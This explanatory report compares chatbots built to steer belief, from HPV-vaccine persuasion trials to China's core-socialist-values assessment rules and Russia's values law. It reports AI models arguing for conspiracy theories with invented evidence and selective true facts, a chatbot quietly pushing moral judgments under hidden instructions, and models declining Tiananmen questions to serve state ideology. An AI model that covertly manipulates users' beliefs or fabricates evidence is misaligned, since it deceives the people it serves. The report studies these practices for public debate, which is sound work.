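# From health messaging to official ideology: chatbots that steer belief and the question of precedent

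## Belief targets in chatbots and who sets them

Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text in order to generate text) are now a common way to look things up. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a survey of six countries in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% of respondents between 2024 and 2025, with finding information as the leading use. Most chatbots try to answer whatever people ask, but a developer can also build one to move its users towards a particular belief. Some developers do this to promote public health, and some governments require it to promote official ideology.

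A vaccine trial from spring 2025 is an example of health messaging. Researchers recruited parents whose children had not, as far as they knew, received the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. Some of these parents talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade parents to ensure their child receives the HPV vaccine" (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*).

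In Chinese chatbots, the belief targets are ideological. According to Ball and Hackemann, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and amplify the Chinese Communist Party's positions on subjects such as Taiwan. Their makers are subject to a 2023 rule that generative AI must uphold core socialist values, the Party's official list of twelve values.

The vaccine chatbot has a public-interest target, meaning that its makers justify the steering by its benefit to users or the public. The Chinese companies work under an ideological mandate, a legal duty to make answers conform to official political or moral values. Many people approve of vaccine chatbots but would be appalled by a chatbot with a party line. The question of precedent is whether accepting the vaccine chatbot makes the party-line chatbot more likely, or harder to oppose. The first is a causal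 claim about what governments will do and the second is a claim about whether critics can still object without contradicting themselves, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

### What counts as a belief target

A belief target is a belief that a chatbot's makers designed it to lead users to hold, whether or not the users asked for that. The definition doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so a chatbot can have a belief target without ever stating a falsehood. In the vaccine trial, the researchers also instructed the chatbot to correct parents' mistakes "with factual information", and a clinician who checked 50 of the more evidence-heavy replies found them all accurate. The chatbot still had a belief target, because the researchers had decided before any conversation began which belief it should lead parents to.

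Compare a chatbot that simply answers accurately. A parent asks whether the HPV vaccine causes infertility, the chatbot answers that it does not, and the parent changes their mind. That is influence without a belief target, so long as the makers would have wanted a different answer had the evidence been different. OpenAI describes roughly this aim in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* commits the models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" by default, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity. (These are intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully live up to them.)

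A chatbot that answers users' own questions can still have a belief target. In a trial in Shanghai and Anhui Province, parents asked a chatbot about HPV vaccination, a median of 12 questions each, and it answered from a library of material that public health experts had checked. A parent using it might never have felt pushed, but Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, write that they designed it to raise uptake and reduce hesitancy. They judged it by how many parents got their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment.

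Refusing dangerous requests is different again. When someone asks for help making a bomb, OpenAI's rules put a hard safety limit ahead of the request, to keep a capability out of the person's hands rather than to influence what they believe. But a refusal can also serve a belief target. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a study of internal differences between language models, includes an example in which Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was asked about the significance of 4 June 1989 in Chinese history. The model declined to answer and offered to help with other history questions. The withheld information could not be used to hurt anyone, but it bears on what people think of the Chinese Communist Party.

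Sometimes users choose to be persuaded. A student preparing for a debate asks a chatbot to argue the other side as hard as it can, or a smoker asks it to talk them out of the next cigarette. The user sets the aim, knows about it and can drop it at any moment. The parents in the American, British and Canadian trial had not chosen persuasion in this way. They had consented to take part in a study, but the screen they read just before the conversation described its purpose as seeing "how humans and AI can engage around complicated topics" and reminded them that "AI is neutral and nonjudgmental". The researchers may have meant only that the chatbot would not scold anyone. Still, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI forbids developers to present an AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and it isn't obvious whether the screen breaks that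 rule.

### Where a target goes in

A developer can give a chatbot a belief target through the text it learns from, its post-training, the standing instructions for each conversation, or filters on its inputs and outputs. Ball and Hackemann compare most of these methods by cost and depth. Roughly, deeper changes cost more.

The first place to intervene is the training text. Developers always filter it to remove material such as duplicates, personal details and pornographic sites, sometimes using only a list of forbidden words. The same tools can remove an event or a point of view. Developers can also add text. For example, the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models. Changing the training text is the most expensive intervention because the model must be trained again, and few organisations have the money, staff and access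 to do this. It is also the most thorough, because a model cannot describe an event that was never in its training text unless someone supplies the information later.

Doctrine in the training text does not prove that a model has a belief target. In May 2024, The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* described a model from a Chinese state institute. Zhuang's *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* reported that the model was still in internal testing. Six of its seven databases dealt mostly with information technology, and Table.Media (2024) concluded that the model was mainly an aid to digital administration, with Xi's philosophy secondary.

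Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from text, when its developer shapes how it answers. Before this stage, the model has not learned to take turns in a conversation or even to answer a question. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. Another method replaces many of the human judgments with a written set of principles. To install a belief target, a developer can choose judges who favor it, rewrite the principles, or train the model to decline listed prompts. This costs much less than training a new model from scratch, and the result lasts, although someone with access to the model can train it away.

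A chatbot without a belief target still reflects values. In a comment to the US Federal Trade Commission, three American digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), point out that post-training always involves choices and that no purely factual version of a model exists to go back to. They're right, so every chatbot reflects someone's judgment. That makes it more useful to have the narrower idea of a belief target, meaning a particular belief that someone set out to produce.

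The easiest place to set a belief target is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user writes anything. In the vaccine trial, the prompt was about a hundred words long, and the researchers did not train the model further. At every turn, their software sent GPT-4o the instructions and the conversation so far. It also filled in a blank in the instructions with the reason for not vaccinating that the parent had rated highest in a survey a week or so earlier. Anyone who can write a paragraph can do this, which is part of the danger. Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its behaviour soon shifted, apparently because of changes to the system prompt. One new instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led to answers praising Hitler.

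A developer can also supply documents at the same point, and whoever chooses them has considerable influence over the answers. Before replying, the chatbot in Shanghai and Anhui looked up passages in a library of material only from health authorities, such as the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention.

Filters work outside the model, checking a question before the model receives it or an answer before the user can keep it. They match keywords or use a second model to classify text as allowed or forbidden. Keyword lists are easy to make, and a good classifier takes some expertise to build, but operators can switch either on or off without changing the model.

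Of these methods, users are most likely to notice a filter on answers. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Users can't see a system prompt, and the parents in the vaccine trial had no way to read theirs, though the researchers have since published it. A user might suspect one if a chatbot's answers changed overnight or kept returning to the same point. Post-training is even harder to notice because the target shows up as the model's ordinary manner, and a gap in the training text leaves no visible sign.

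Specialists with access to the model can do better. In the study of Qwen3-8B, researchers found a pattern of internal activity, which they labeled "CCP alignment", that was absent from the comparison model. When they strengthened related patterns and asked the model "What's on your mind?", it began producing the Party's narratives without being asked about them. This is good evidence that the target sits inside the model rather than in a filter around it, but a parent or student can't run this test at home.

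### Who sets the target, and what the state does about it

Users can set an aim for their own conversations. Companies can set targets for everyone who uses their products, as Musk did with Grok, or promise not to, as OpenAI did when it said it would never use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. Health agencies can choose a target or, as in Shanghai and Anhui, supply the content that serves one. A legislature can write a target into law, as Russia's did in 2026 when it tied official status for AI models to "traditional values". University researchers can also set targets, as they did when they wrote the instruction in the HPV trial with GPT-4o.

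The state's involvement with a target is a separate matter. It can take five forms, ordered here by how difficult they make it for a chatbot's provider to refuse, from least to most.

1. The state permits the target. Musk's changes to Grok were an owner's decision about his own product, and Ball and Hackemann note that the First Amendment, which protects speech from the American government, may to some extent protect such decisions.

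2. The state speaks through its own chatbot. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, which, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites. It first answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 presidential election. A day later, as The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) recounts, it met the same question by declining to comment on past elections, though it went on contradicting President Trump about inflation. Whether anyone had changed the settings was unclear, which is about as much as an outsider can usually learn.

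3. The state funds or buys a chatbot. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid part of the cost of the trial with GPT-4o and had no say in its design. A funder can also walk away. Steenstra (2026), in *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions*, describes an animated character that talked with parents and adolescents about HPV vaccination; the NIH ended the grant five months into the trial, with 50 of a planned 875 pairs recruited. When the state is the buyer, it can attach a procurement condition, a requirement that applies only to the products it buys.

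4. The state presses companies informally. Officials make their wishes known without a binding order, and companies have to guess what ignoring them would cost. Ball and Hackemann give the example of the Trump administration's pressure on technology companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models.

5. The state compels all providers. China's rule on core socialist values is the plainest case.

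A university can turn down a grant at step 3 and use other funding, but a company that refuses to comply at step 5 has to leave the market, and its users can no longer choose its chatbot.

The scale does not rank the targets themselves. A legislature could compel every chatbot in the country to promote vaccination, which would be a public-interest target at step 5, and an owner can push his politics on millions of users at step 1. The same government can also act at more than one step. The HPV chatbot in Shanghai and Anhui falls somewhere around steps 2 and 3. Researchers built it, state health bodies supplied the facts, class teachers handled recruitment, and parents got a reminder every four days that they were free to ignore. The government whose health agencies supplied those facts also compels every provider to uphold core socialist values.

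## What vaccine and debunking chatbots change in people's minds

If health agencies and others stopped using chatbots to change beliefs in the public interest, they would remove any precedent this sets but lose whatever good it does. Several trials have roughly measured this benefit, at least for vaccines. Other experiments test whether chatbots are better at persuading people of true claims than false ones. If chatbots could persuade people only of true things, a government with a false doctrine would gain little from copying the technique.

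### Three trials of HPV chatbots

The trial in Shanghai and Anhui Province is the best evidence that a chatbot built on a language model can get children vaccinated. In early 2024, Hou and colleagues randomly split 180 school classes in half. Parents in one half could use the chatbot for two weeks, while the others got only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. By the end, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had either had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, against 1.8% of the 1,377 parents in the other group. The chatbot group was also more likely to have asked a health professional about the vaccine (49% against 18%).

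Most of that 7.1% consists of bookings. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other group, while parents reported another 75 and 24 appointments, respectively, in a survey. Two weeks is a short time to get this vaccine in China, where most families pay for it themselves and the version they prefer can have a waiting list of six months or more. A bigger problem is that only the chatbot group got regular reminders, which may account for some of the difference. The other parents also had nothing new to read, so the trial didn't test whether a good leaflet would have worked as well.

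The parents' beliefs hardly changed. The share willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. Confidence in the vaccine rose slightly in both, and both differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Parents with the chatbot did learn more. Their average score on a ten-point test of knowledge and rumours rose from 6.3 to 7.1, while the other group's barely changed.

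So about three quarters of these parents were willing before the trial began, but very few had acted on it. The chatbot most likely helped some of them do what they already meant to do. Safety and side effects were the most common subject, at 24% of questions, but parents also asked who was eligible, what the vaccine cost and where to book.

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* describes an American trial that compared a chatbot with a brochure. In October 2025 the researchers recruited 7,368 people who had an unvaccinated child of eligible age or no children yet. All had rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some talked with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model told to persuade them. Others read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, or chatted with the model about something unrelated.

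Compared with the unrelated chat, the persuasive chatbot raised the intention to vaccinate a son by 9.73 points and a daughter by 7.72. The brochure raised these intentions by 8.04 and 5.51 points. The chatbot's lead of about two points over the brochure could have been chance. Changes of more than 30 points were more common with the chatbot, though the researchers looked for that pattern only afterwards. More people dropped out of the chatbot and brochure groups (12% and 14%) than out of the unrelated chat (5%), but the results held up when the researchers assumed the dropouts had not changed their minds. The main limitation is that the trial measured intentions rather than vaccinations, and some participants had no child to vaccinate.

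The trial with GPT-4o in the United States, Canada and Britain followed parents for longer. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents to see no message, read their government's HPV material for at least three minutes, or talk with a chatbot for three minutes. One version of the chatbot gave the model's usual long answers, and the other gave shorter, chattier ones.

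Immediately afterwards, all of these had raised parents' intentions to vaccinate compared with no message. The official material raised them by 0.53 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), the ordinary chatbot by 0.48 and the chatty one by 0.33. After 45 days, parents who had read the official material were still keener to vaccinate than parents who had seen nothing, but those who had used either chatbot were not. An earlier analysis of 930 parents, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), puts the official material's lasting effect at 7.4 points out of 100. Neither the official material nor the chatbots made parents more likely to report that their child had been vaccinated or to click through to a pharmacy appointment.

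The choice of comparison may explain much of why one trial found a chatbot so useful and another found it no better than a web page. Sehgal and colleagues point to an earlier American trial, by Xu and colleagues, in which a chatbot beat a CDC brochure by about four points. Parents in that trial had to spend only one minute with the brochure but spent an average of twelve with the chatbot. In the 45-day trial, the official material was 589 to 680 words long and the chatbots wrote an average of 623 words per conversation, so parents in each group had about the same amount to read.

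### Does a health agency need a persuasive chatbot?

On this evidence, health agencies probably don't need chatbots to persuade parents to vaccinate. Reading a leaflet for a few minutes worked about as well as a chatbot on the day and better six weeks later. A leaflet is also easier to monitor, because every parent gets the same text and any critic can read all of it. It is still an attempt to persuade, so an agency could give up persuasive chatbots and continue making the case for vaccines.

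A leaflet works only if people read it. The researchers made parents stay on the page for three minutes, and in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), Neil Sehgal wondered whether hesitant parents would choose to do that. Parents in the trial spent 70 seconds longer with the ordinary chatbot than with the reading material. A chatbot might therefore reach people who would never finish a leaflet, but none of these three trials tested that. The trials also used older models from the GPT-4 family, and a current model could do better.

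Even a much more persuasive chatbot might not raise vaccination rates much, because people's beliefs are often not what stops them. Alison Buttenheim, one of Sehgal's co-authors, told Penn Engineering that "Vaccination is more than a communication problem". The researchers list time, money and access to a doctor among the other obstacles. They also cite a review of 88 vaccine promotion trials, which found that informing people and correcting misinformation had no detectable effect on vaccination rates.

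*A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024) provides the firmest result on actual vaccination. The study covered 249,705 adults in Chaco province who had already had at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A third of them got a WhatsApp chatbot that used fixed menus and did not argue with anyone. It told them whether they were due another dose, found the nearest vaccination centre, asked them to pick a day and reminded them the evening before. Another third got a single reminder message, and the rest got nothing.

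Health ministry records showed that 0.7% of people who received neither a reminder nor the chatbot had their next dose within four weeks. The reminder increased this by about 0.6 percentage points and the chatbot by about 1.6. These effects were small, but demand was very low at the time, and the researchers estimated the cost at $46 per extra vaccination. The trial excluded people who had never had a dose because the researchers thought a booking aid was unlikely to help them, so it didn't test whether the chatbot works on people who are firmly against vaccines.

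Three smaller trials in Hong Kong are harder to interpret.

- Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, found that 68% of South Asian residents who used a scripted chatbot had a flu vaccination within three months, against 2% of those who did not. That is far larger than anything else in this field. The chatbot came with reminders, booking instructions and human assistants, the other group got no vaccine messages at all, and the researchers randomised only six community centres, so a difference between centres could have distorted the result. The same chatbot had no clear effect on COVID-19 vaccination.

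- Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave 45 older people a chatbot that answered questions about the flu vaccine. Fifteen of them got vaccinated, compared with 8 of 55 people in a separate study. Participants proved it with receipts, but chance did not decide who got the chatbot.

- Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, compared a five-week chatbot course on COVID-19 vaccines with weekly links to government websites, among 177 hesitant adults. Hesitancy, the main outcome, did not differ clearly between the groups.

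The course did raise people's trust in the Hong Kong government as a source of vaccine information, by about half a standard deviation. One of its five lessons was about the government's own efforts. The researchers had a medical reason for including it, since people who distrust a government are less likely to take its advice on vaccines. But a chatbot meant to reduce vaccine hesitancy also improved its users' view of the authorities. The trial was small and the researchers removed outlying scores before the analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

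If health agencies gave up persuasive chatbots, they would lose a quick rise in vaccination intentions that may fade within weeks, and perhaps a few people whose minds change a lot. They could keep leaflets, reminders, booking tools and chatbots that simply answer questions accurately. Accurate answers may be most of what parents in Shanghai and Anhui found useful. The loss is small enough to make the argument from precedent worth considering, though better models or longer conversations could change this assessment.

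### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Much of the hope that chatbots favour the truth comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence. Their belief fell and stayed lower, even among people for whom the theory was an important part of their worldview. In later work described in Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, people who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's rational use of evidence. If evidence is what persuades people, it seems natural to expect a chatbot to do worse when it argues for something false.

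In January 2026, some of the same researchers published a direct test, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026). Across three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then discussed it, typically for five or six minutes, with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false.

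The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that other researchers had retrained to refuse as little as possible, and the second used the ordinary version. Both versions were allowed to invent evidence. Neither experiment showed a clear advantage for the truth, since on average the model raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it.

The researchers later added a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models. Three of the models usually did as they were told, with these results:

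| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points out of 100) | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Claude made false claims about half as often as the other two models and still raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but these results give no sign that making more false claims makes a chatbot more persuasive. People can't easily check what a chatbot tells them during a conversation, so an invented fact can persuade them as well as a real one.

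The truth did have some advantages. Very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. The effects of misleading conversations were also reversible. The researchers later told participants that the chatbot might have used false information, then had them talk with a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims one by one. Participants typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is reassuring, but it depends on someone being willing and free to issue the correction.

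Debunking had its biggest advantage in what people were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When the chatbot argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, and by 4 with Gemini, and none of these three increases was clearly more than chance.

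Belief had moved by about the same amount in both directions, so it does not explain the gap. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. (The posts were hypothetical, since it would have been unethical to have people spread conspiracy theories for real.) If that explanation is right, fear of embarrassment holds people back, and the experiment can't show that this fear would favour the truth everywhere. In a country where contradicting the official account is risky, the same caution could favour that account.

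### What happens when the chatbot has to be accurate

In the third of the original experiments, the researchers used ordinary GPT-4o again, but instead of allowing it to invent evidence, they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments for either side. This made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but no worse at debunking them.

Part of the reason is that the model no longer always promoted a theory when told to. In about 15% of such conversations, it made no real attempt. Often it began by laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14 points. Even when the model did try to promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of that of ordinary GPT-4o without the rule.

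That still leaves quite a lot of persuasion, because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements by choosing the suspicious ones, leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a connection. The researchers call this paltering. Even without the accuracy rule, most of what the model said in favour of conspiracy theories was true. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and 5 in the third. Checking a chatbot's claims one at a time would catch little of this kind of persuasion.

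The fourth model in the later experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, behaved as if it had been given an accuracy rule, although it hadn't. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and more often argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points, and fewer than 4% of the model's claims were false. So a developer can build a capable model that resists instructions to mislead. But the three other companies had not done so, and a developer that wanted a model to produce propaganda on instruction could build one without that resistance.

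An accuracy rule does little to make a vaccine chatbot less persuasive. In the trial of 7,368 Americans, a separate AI model checked all 15,559 claims the chatbot made and rated only 0.4% medically inaccurate, yet the chatbot still moved people. The same rule would make a chatbot less persuasive when it promotes a false doctrine, provided that whoever runs the chatbot wants the rule and the model follows it. Without the rule, chatbots changed beliefs by nearly the same amount on average whether they argued for the true side or the false one.

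All four experiments used undecided people, who are presumably the easiest to persuade. The results don't show that a chatbot could turn a firm sceptic into a believer, or a firm believer into a sceptic.

### Moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change moral judgments, which, unlike conspiracy theories, can't be fact-checked. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who is bad at the job. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

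The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the middle of the scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the high ratings averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 straight after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Twenty-six of them had also given low ratings, which rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed with the neutral chatbot stayed about the same. People's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed much less consistently.

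The change in ratings could reflect regression to the mean, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. The neutral conversations don't rule this out, since the average rating there began near the middle, where drift from above and below would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Their evidence that people didn't notice the manipulation is also indirect. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but they could still have been suspicious. A larger study that randomly assigned the direction of the push would be much more convincing.

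If the finding holds up in such a study, it shows a limit of the accuracy rule. A chatbot could argue either that promoting a relative is a serious wrong or that it is a forgivable act of loyalty, without making a false statement. Much of what governments mean by official values consists of judgments like these. A clinician can check whether a vaccine chatbot is right about infertility, but no one can check in the same way which direction a chatbot should push someone's view of loyalty.

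## How China and Russia write official values into chatbot rules

A government that wants chatbots to uphold patriotism or loyalty has to turn those values into requirements that companies can meet and officials can check. China began doing this in 2023 and now has a detailed testing procedure. Russia passed its first AI law in July 2026 and had only a draft of its test by the end of November. The Chinese rules bind every company that offers a chatbot to the public, but the Russian values check applies only to developers that want a special official status.

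### Article 4 of China's Interim Measures

The main Chinese rule is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. It covers services for the public in mainland China and exempts companies and universities that only develop a model or use it internally. Article 4 has five clauses:

1. Uphold the core socialist values, and do not produce content that the law bans. The clause names incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, threats to national security, harm to the nation's image, separatism, damage to national unity and social stability, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information".
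2. Prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex, age, health and so on, from the choice of training data onwards.
3. Respect intellectual property and trade secrets, and do not use algorithms or data to build a monopoly.
4. Do not endanger anyone's physical or mental health, or violate their privacy, reputation or other rights.
5. Make the service more transparent and its answers more accurate and reliable.

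Clauses 2 to 5 and parts of clause 1 would look ordinary in a European law. Germany, for example, punishes incitement to ethnic hatred, and many countries ban the promotion of terrorism. The ban on false information overlaps only partly with foreign law. Democracies usually outlaw particular kinds of falsehood, such as fraud, defamation and misleading advertising, and a court can decide whether the statement was false and whom it hurt. Article 4 bans "fake and harmful information" in general, without defining it.

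The bans that protect the state can apply even to answers that are true and injure nobody. An accurate account of a famine, for example, can harm the nation's image or disturb social stability.

The opening words of clause 1 go further than any ban because they specify what the provider must promote. Read literally, they require the provider to take the Party's side. A chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all could comply with every ban, but it would not be upholding any values.

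### The twelve values and their history

The Party announced the twelve values at its national congress in November 2012. Four describe the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four describe society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four describe the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness). The Party also decides what these words mean, which is a problem even though few people would object to the list itself. The Party's version of democracy, for instance, has no competitive elections for national office.

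Most of the bans are older than the values. In 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, banned websites from publishing content that endangers national security, harms the nation's honour, incites ethnic hatred or spreads rumours. The values entered internet law with the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017 and commits the state to promoting them. Content rules that took effect in March 2020 made cultivating the values the basis for managing what appears online. Rules on recommendation algorithms (March 2022) and on AI-generated media such as deepfakes (January 2023) both listed promoting the values among their aims.

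China's draft rules for generative AI, published in April 2023, required generated content to "reflect" core socialist values, and the final text in July required providers to "uphold" them. Over about six years, promoting these values had gone from a commitment by the state to an obligation on companies. Chinese regulators had already applied both the phrase and the bans to earlier technologies before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which is relevant to whether they needed a foreign precedent.

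### From a value to a pass mark

Under Article 17, services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must go through a security assessment, and their providers must file their algorithms with the authorities. A chatbot that answers anyone's questions about current affairs fits that description.

TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, set criteria for the assessment in February 2024. Its technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), specifies what companies should test and how well a model must do. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) followed as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and has been in force since 1 November 2025. Companies that take the assessment, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the national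 standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. The group on core socialist values has eight entries, which repeat the bans in Article 4 almost word for word. They include subversion, separatism, harm to the national image and, as a final catch-all, anything else the law prohibits. The twelve values themselves do not appear, and no test measures whether a chatbot makes people friendlier or more dedicated. In the assessment, a model upholds the values mainly by not producing banned content.

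One of the eight entries is "false and harmful information". A chatbot that told parents the HPV vaccine causes infertility could therefore count as violating core socialist values, under the same heading as one that called for the end of Party rule. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. An official defending the assessment can truthfully say that much of it protects users.

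To run the assessment, a company prepares a library of keywords and three banks of questions:

| What the company prepares | Minimum size | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords for spotting banned content | 10,000 | None; the library is a tool for other checks |
| Questions that could draw out any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers to 1,000 sampled questions are free of all the risks |
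| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% of 300 sampled questions |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | It refuses at most 5% of 300 sampled questions |

The rules give political content extra weight. The keyword library must have at least 200 entries for each of the eight values risks but only 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the other risks have no minimum. Staff must update the keywords at least weekly and the test questions at least monthly.

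The question banks total at least 3,000 questions, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000. The published figures are minimums, and officials may have asked for more than the documents require, so the figures are a poor guide to how much work a company actually does.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. A company whose model falls short has to change the model itself, most likely in post-training, because adding a filter that deletes bad answers wouldn't affect the result.

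The companies run these tests themselves or hire an outside assessor. Under the 2024 document, they submit the results when they file. For an in-house assessment, the document requires at least three managers to sign the report, including the company's legal representative and the person responsible for its legal section, though one person can sign in two of these roles. The state therefore needs few examiners of its own and knows who is responsible if a report is wrong.

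The 2025 standard kept the figures but moved most of them, including the refusal rates, into an appendix marked "for reference", while the 90% pass mark stayed in the main text. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. In a note on their translation of the standard, which the State Administration for Market Regulation issued, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) say it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete. A recommended standard still matters when officials use it to judge filings, and according to its text, this one supports that work.

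### Why refusing everything fails the test

The set of questions that a model should not refuse does the most to restore the positive duty in Article 4. The questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 on each. A model fails if it refuses more than 5% of the sample, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid the subject of China.

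The model has to answer questions about the political system without harming the national image or undermining stability. The easiest way to do this is to repeat the official account. The test therefore rewards reframing, which means answering the question but replacing other accounts with the official one.

The 2024 document was more direct, requiring providers to check what users typed in every conversation "so as to guide the model to generate positive content". The 2025 standard's requirements for models omit that line. Both documents take an unusual view of accuracy, telling companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Science and the mainstream view in China usually agree on vaccines, but the state has spent decades shaping the mainstream view of modern Chinese history.

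### One question, from training to a suspended account

Suppose a Chinese company's safety team is considering how a new chatbot should handle the question that Qwen3-8B declined in the study of model differences, "What is the significance of 4 June 1989 in Chinese history?" Neither document mentions the Tiananmen Square massacre, so the team has to work out what the rules require.

Before collecting training text from a website, staff check a sample and reject the site if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". A foreign site with many articles on the killing of protesters could fail. The team then filters the remaining text. A manual check of 4,000 items must find at least 96% of them clean, and a software check of at least a tenth of all the text must find at least 98% of it clean. The date, 4 June, is an obvious keyword, and weekly updates to the keyword list let staff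 add codes such as "35 May", which Chinese internet users have written to get round the censors.

Some accounts of the massacre will probably get past the filters, so post-training comes next. Annotators label answers as safe or unsafe, and a second person reviews every safety label. The company can use these labels to train the model to decline the question or give an answer the annotators accept.

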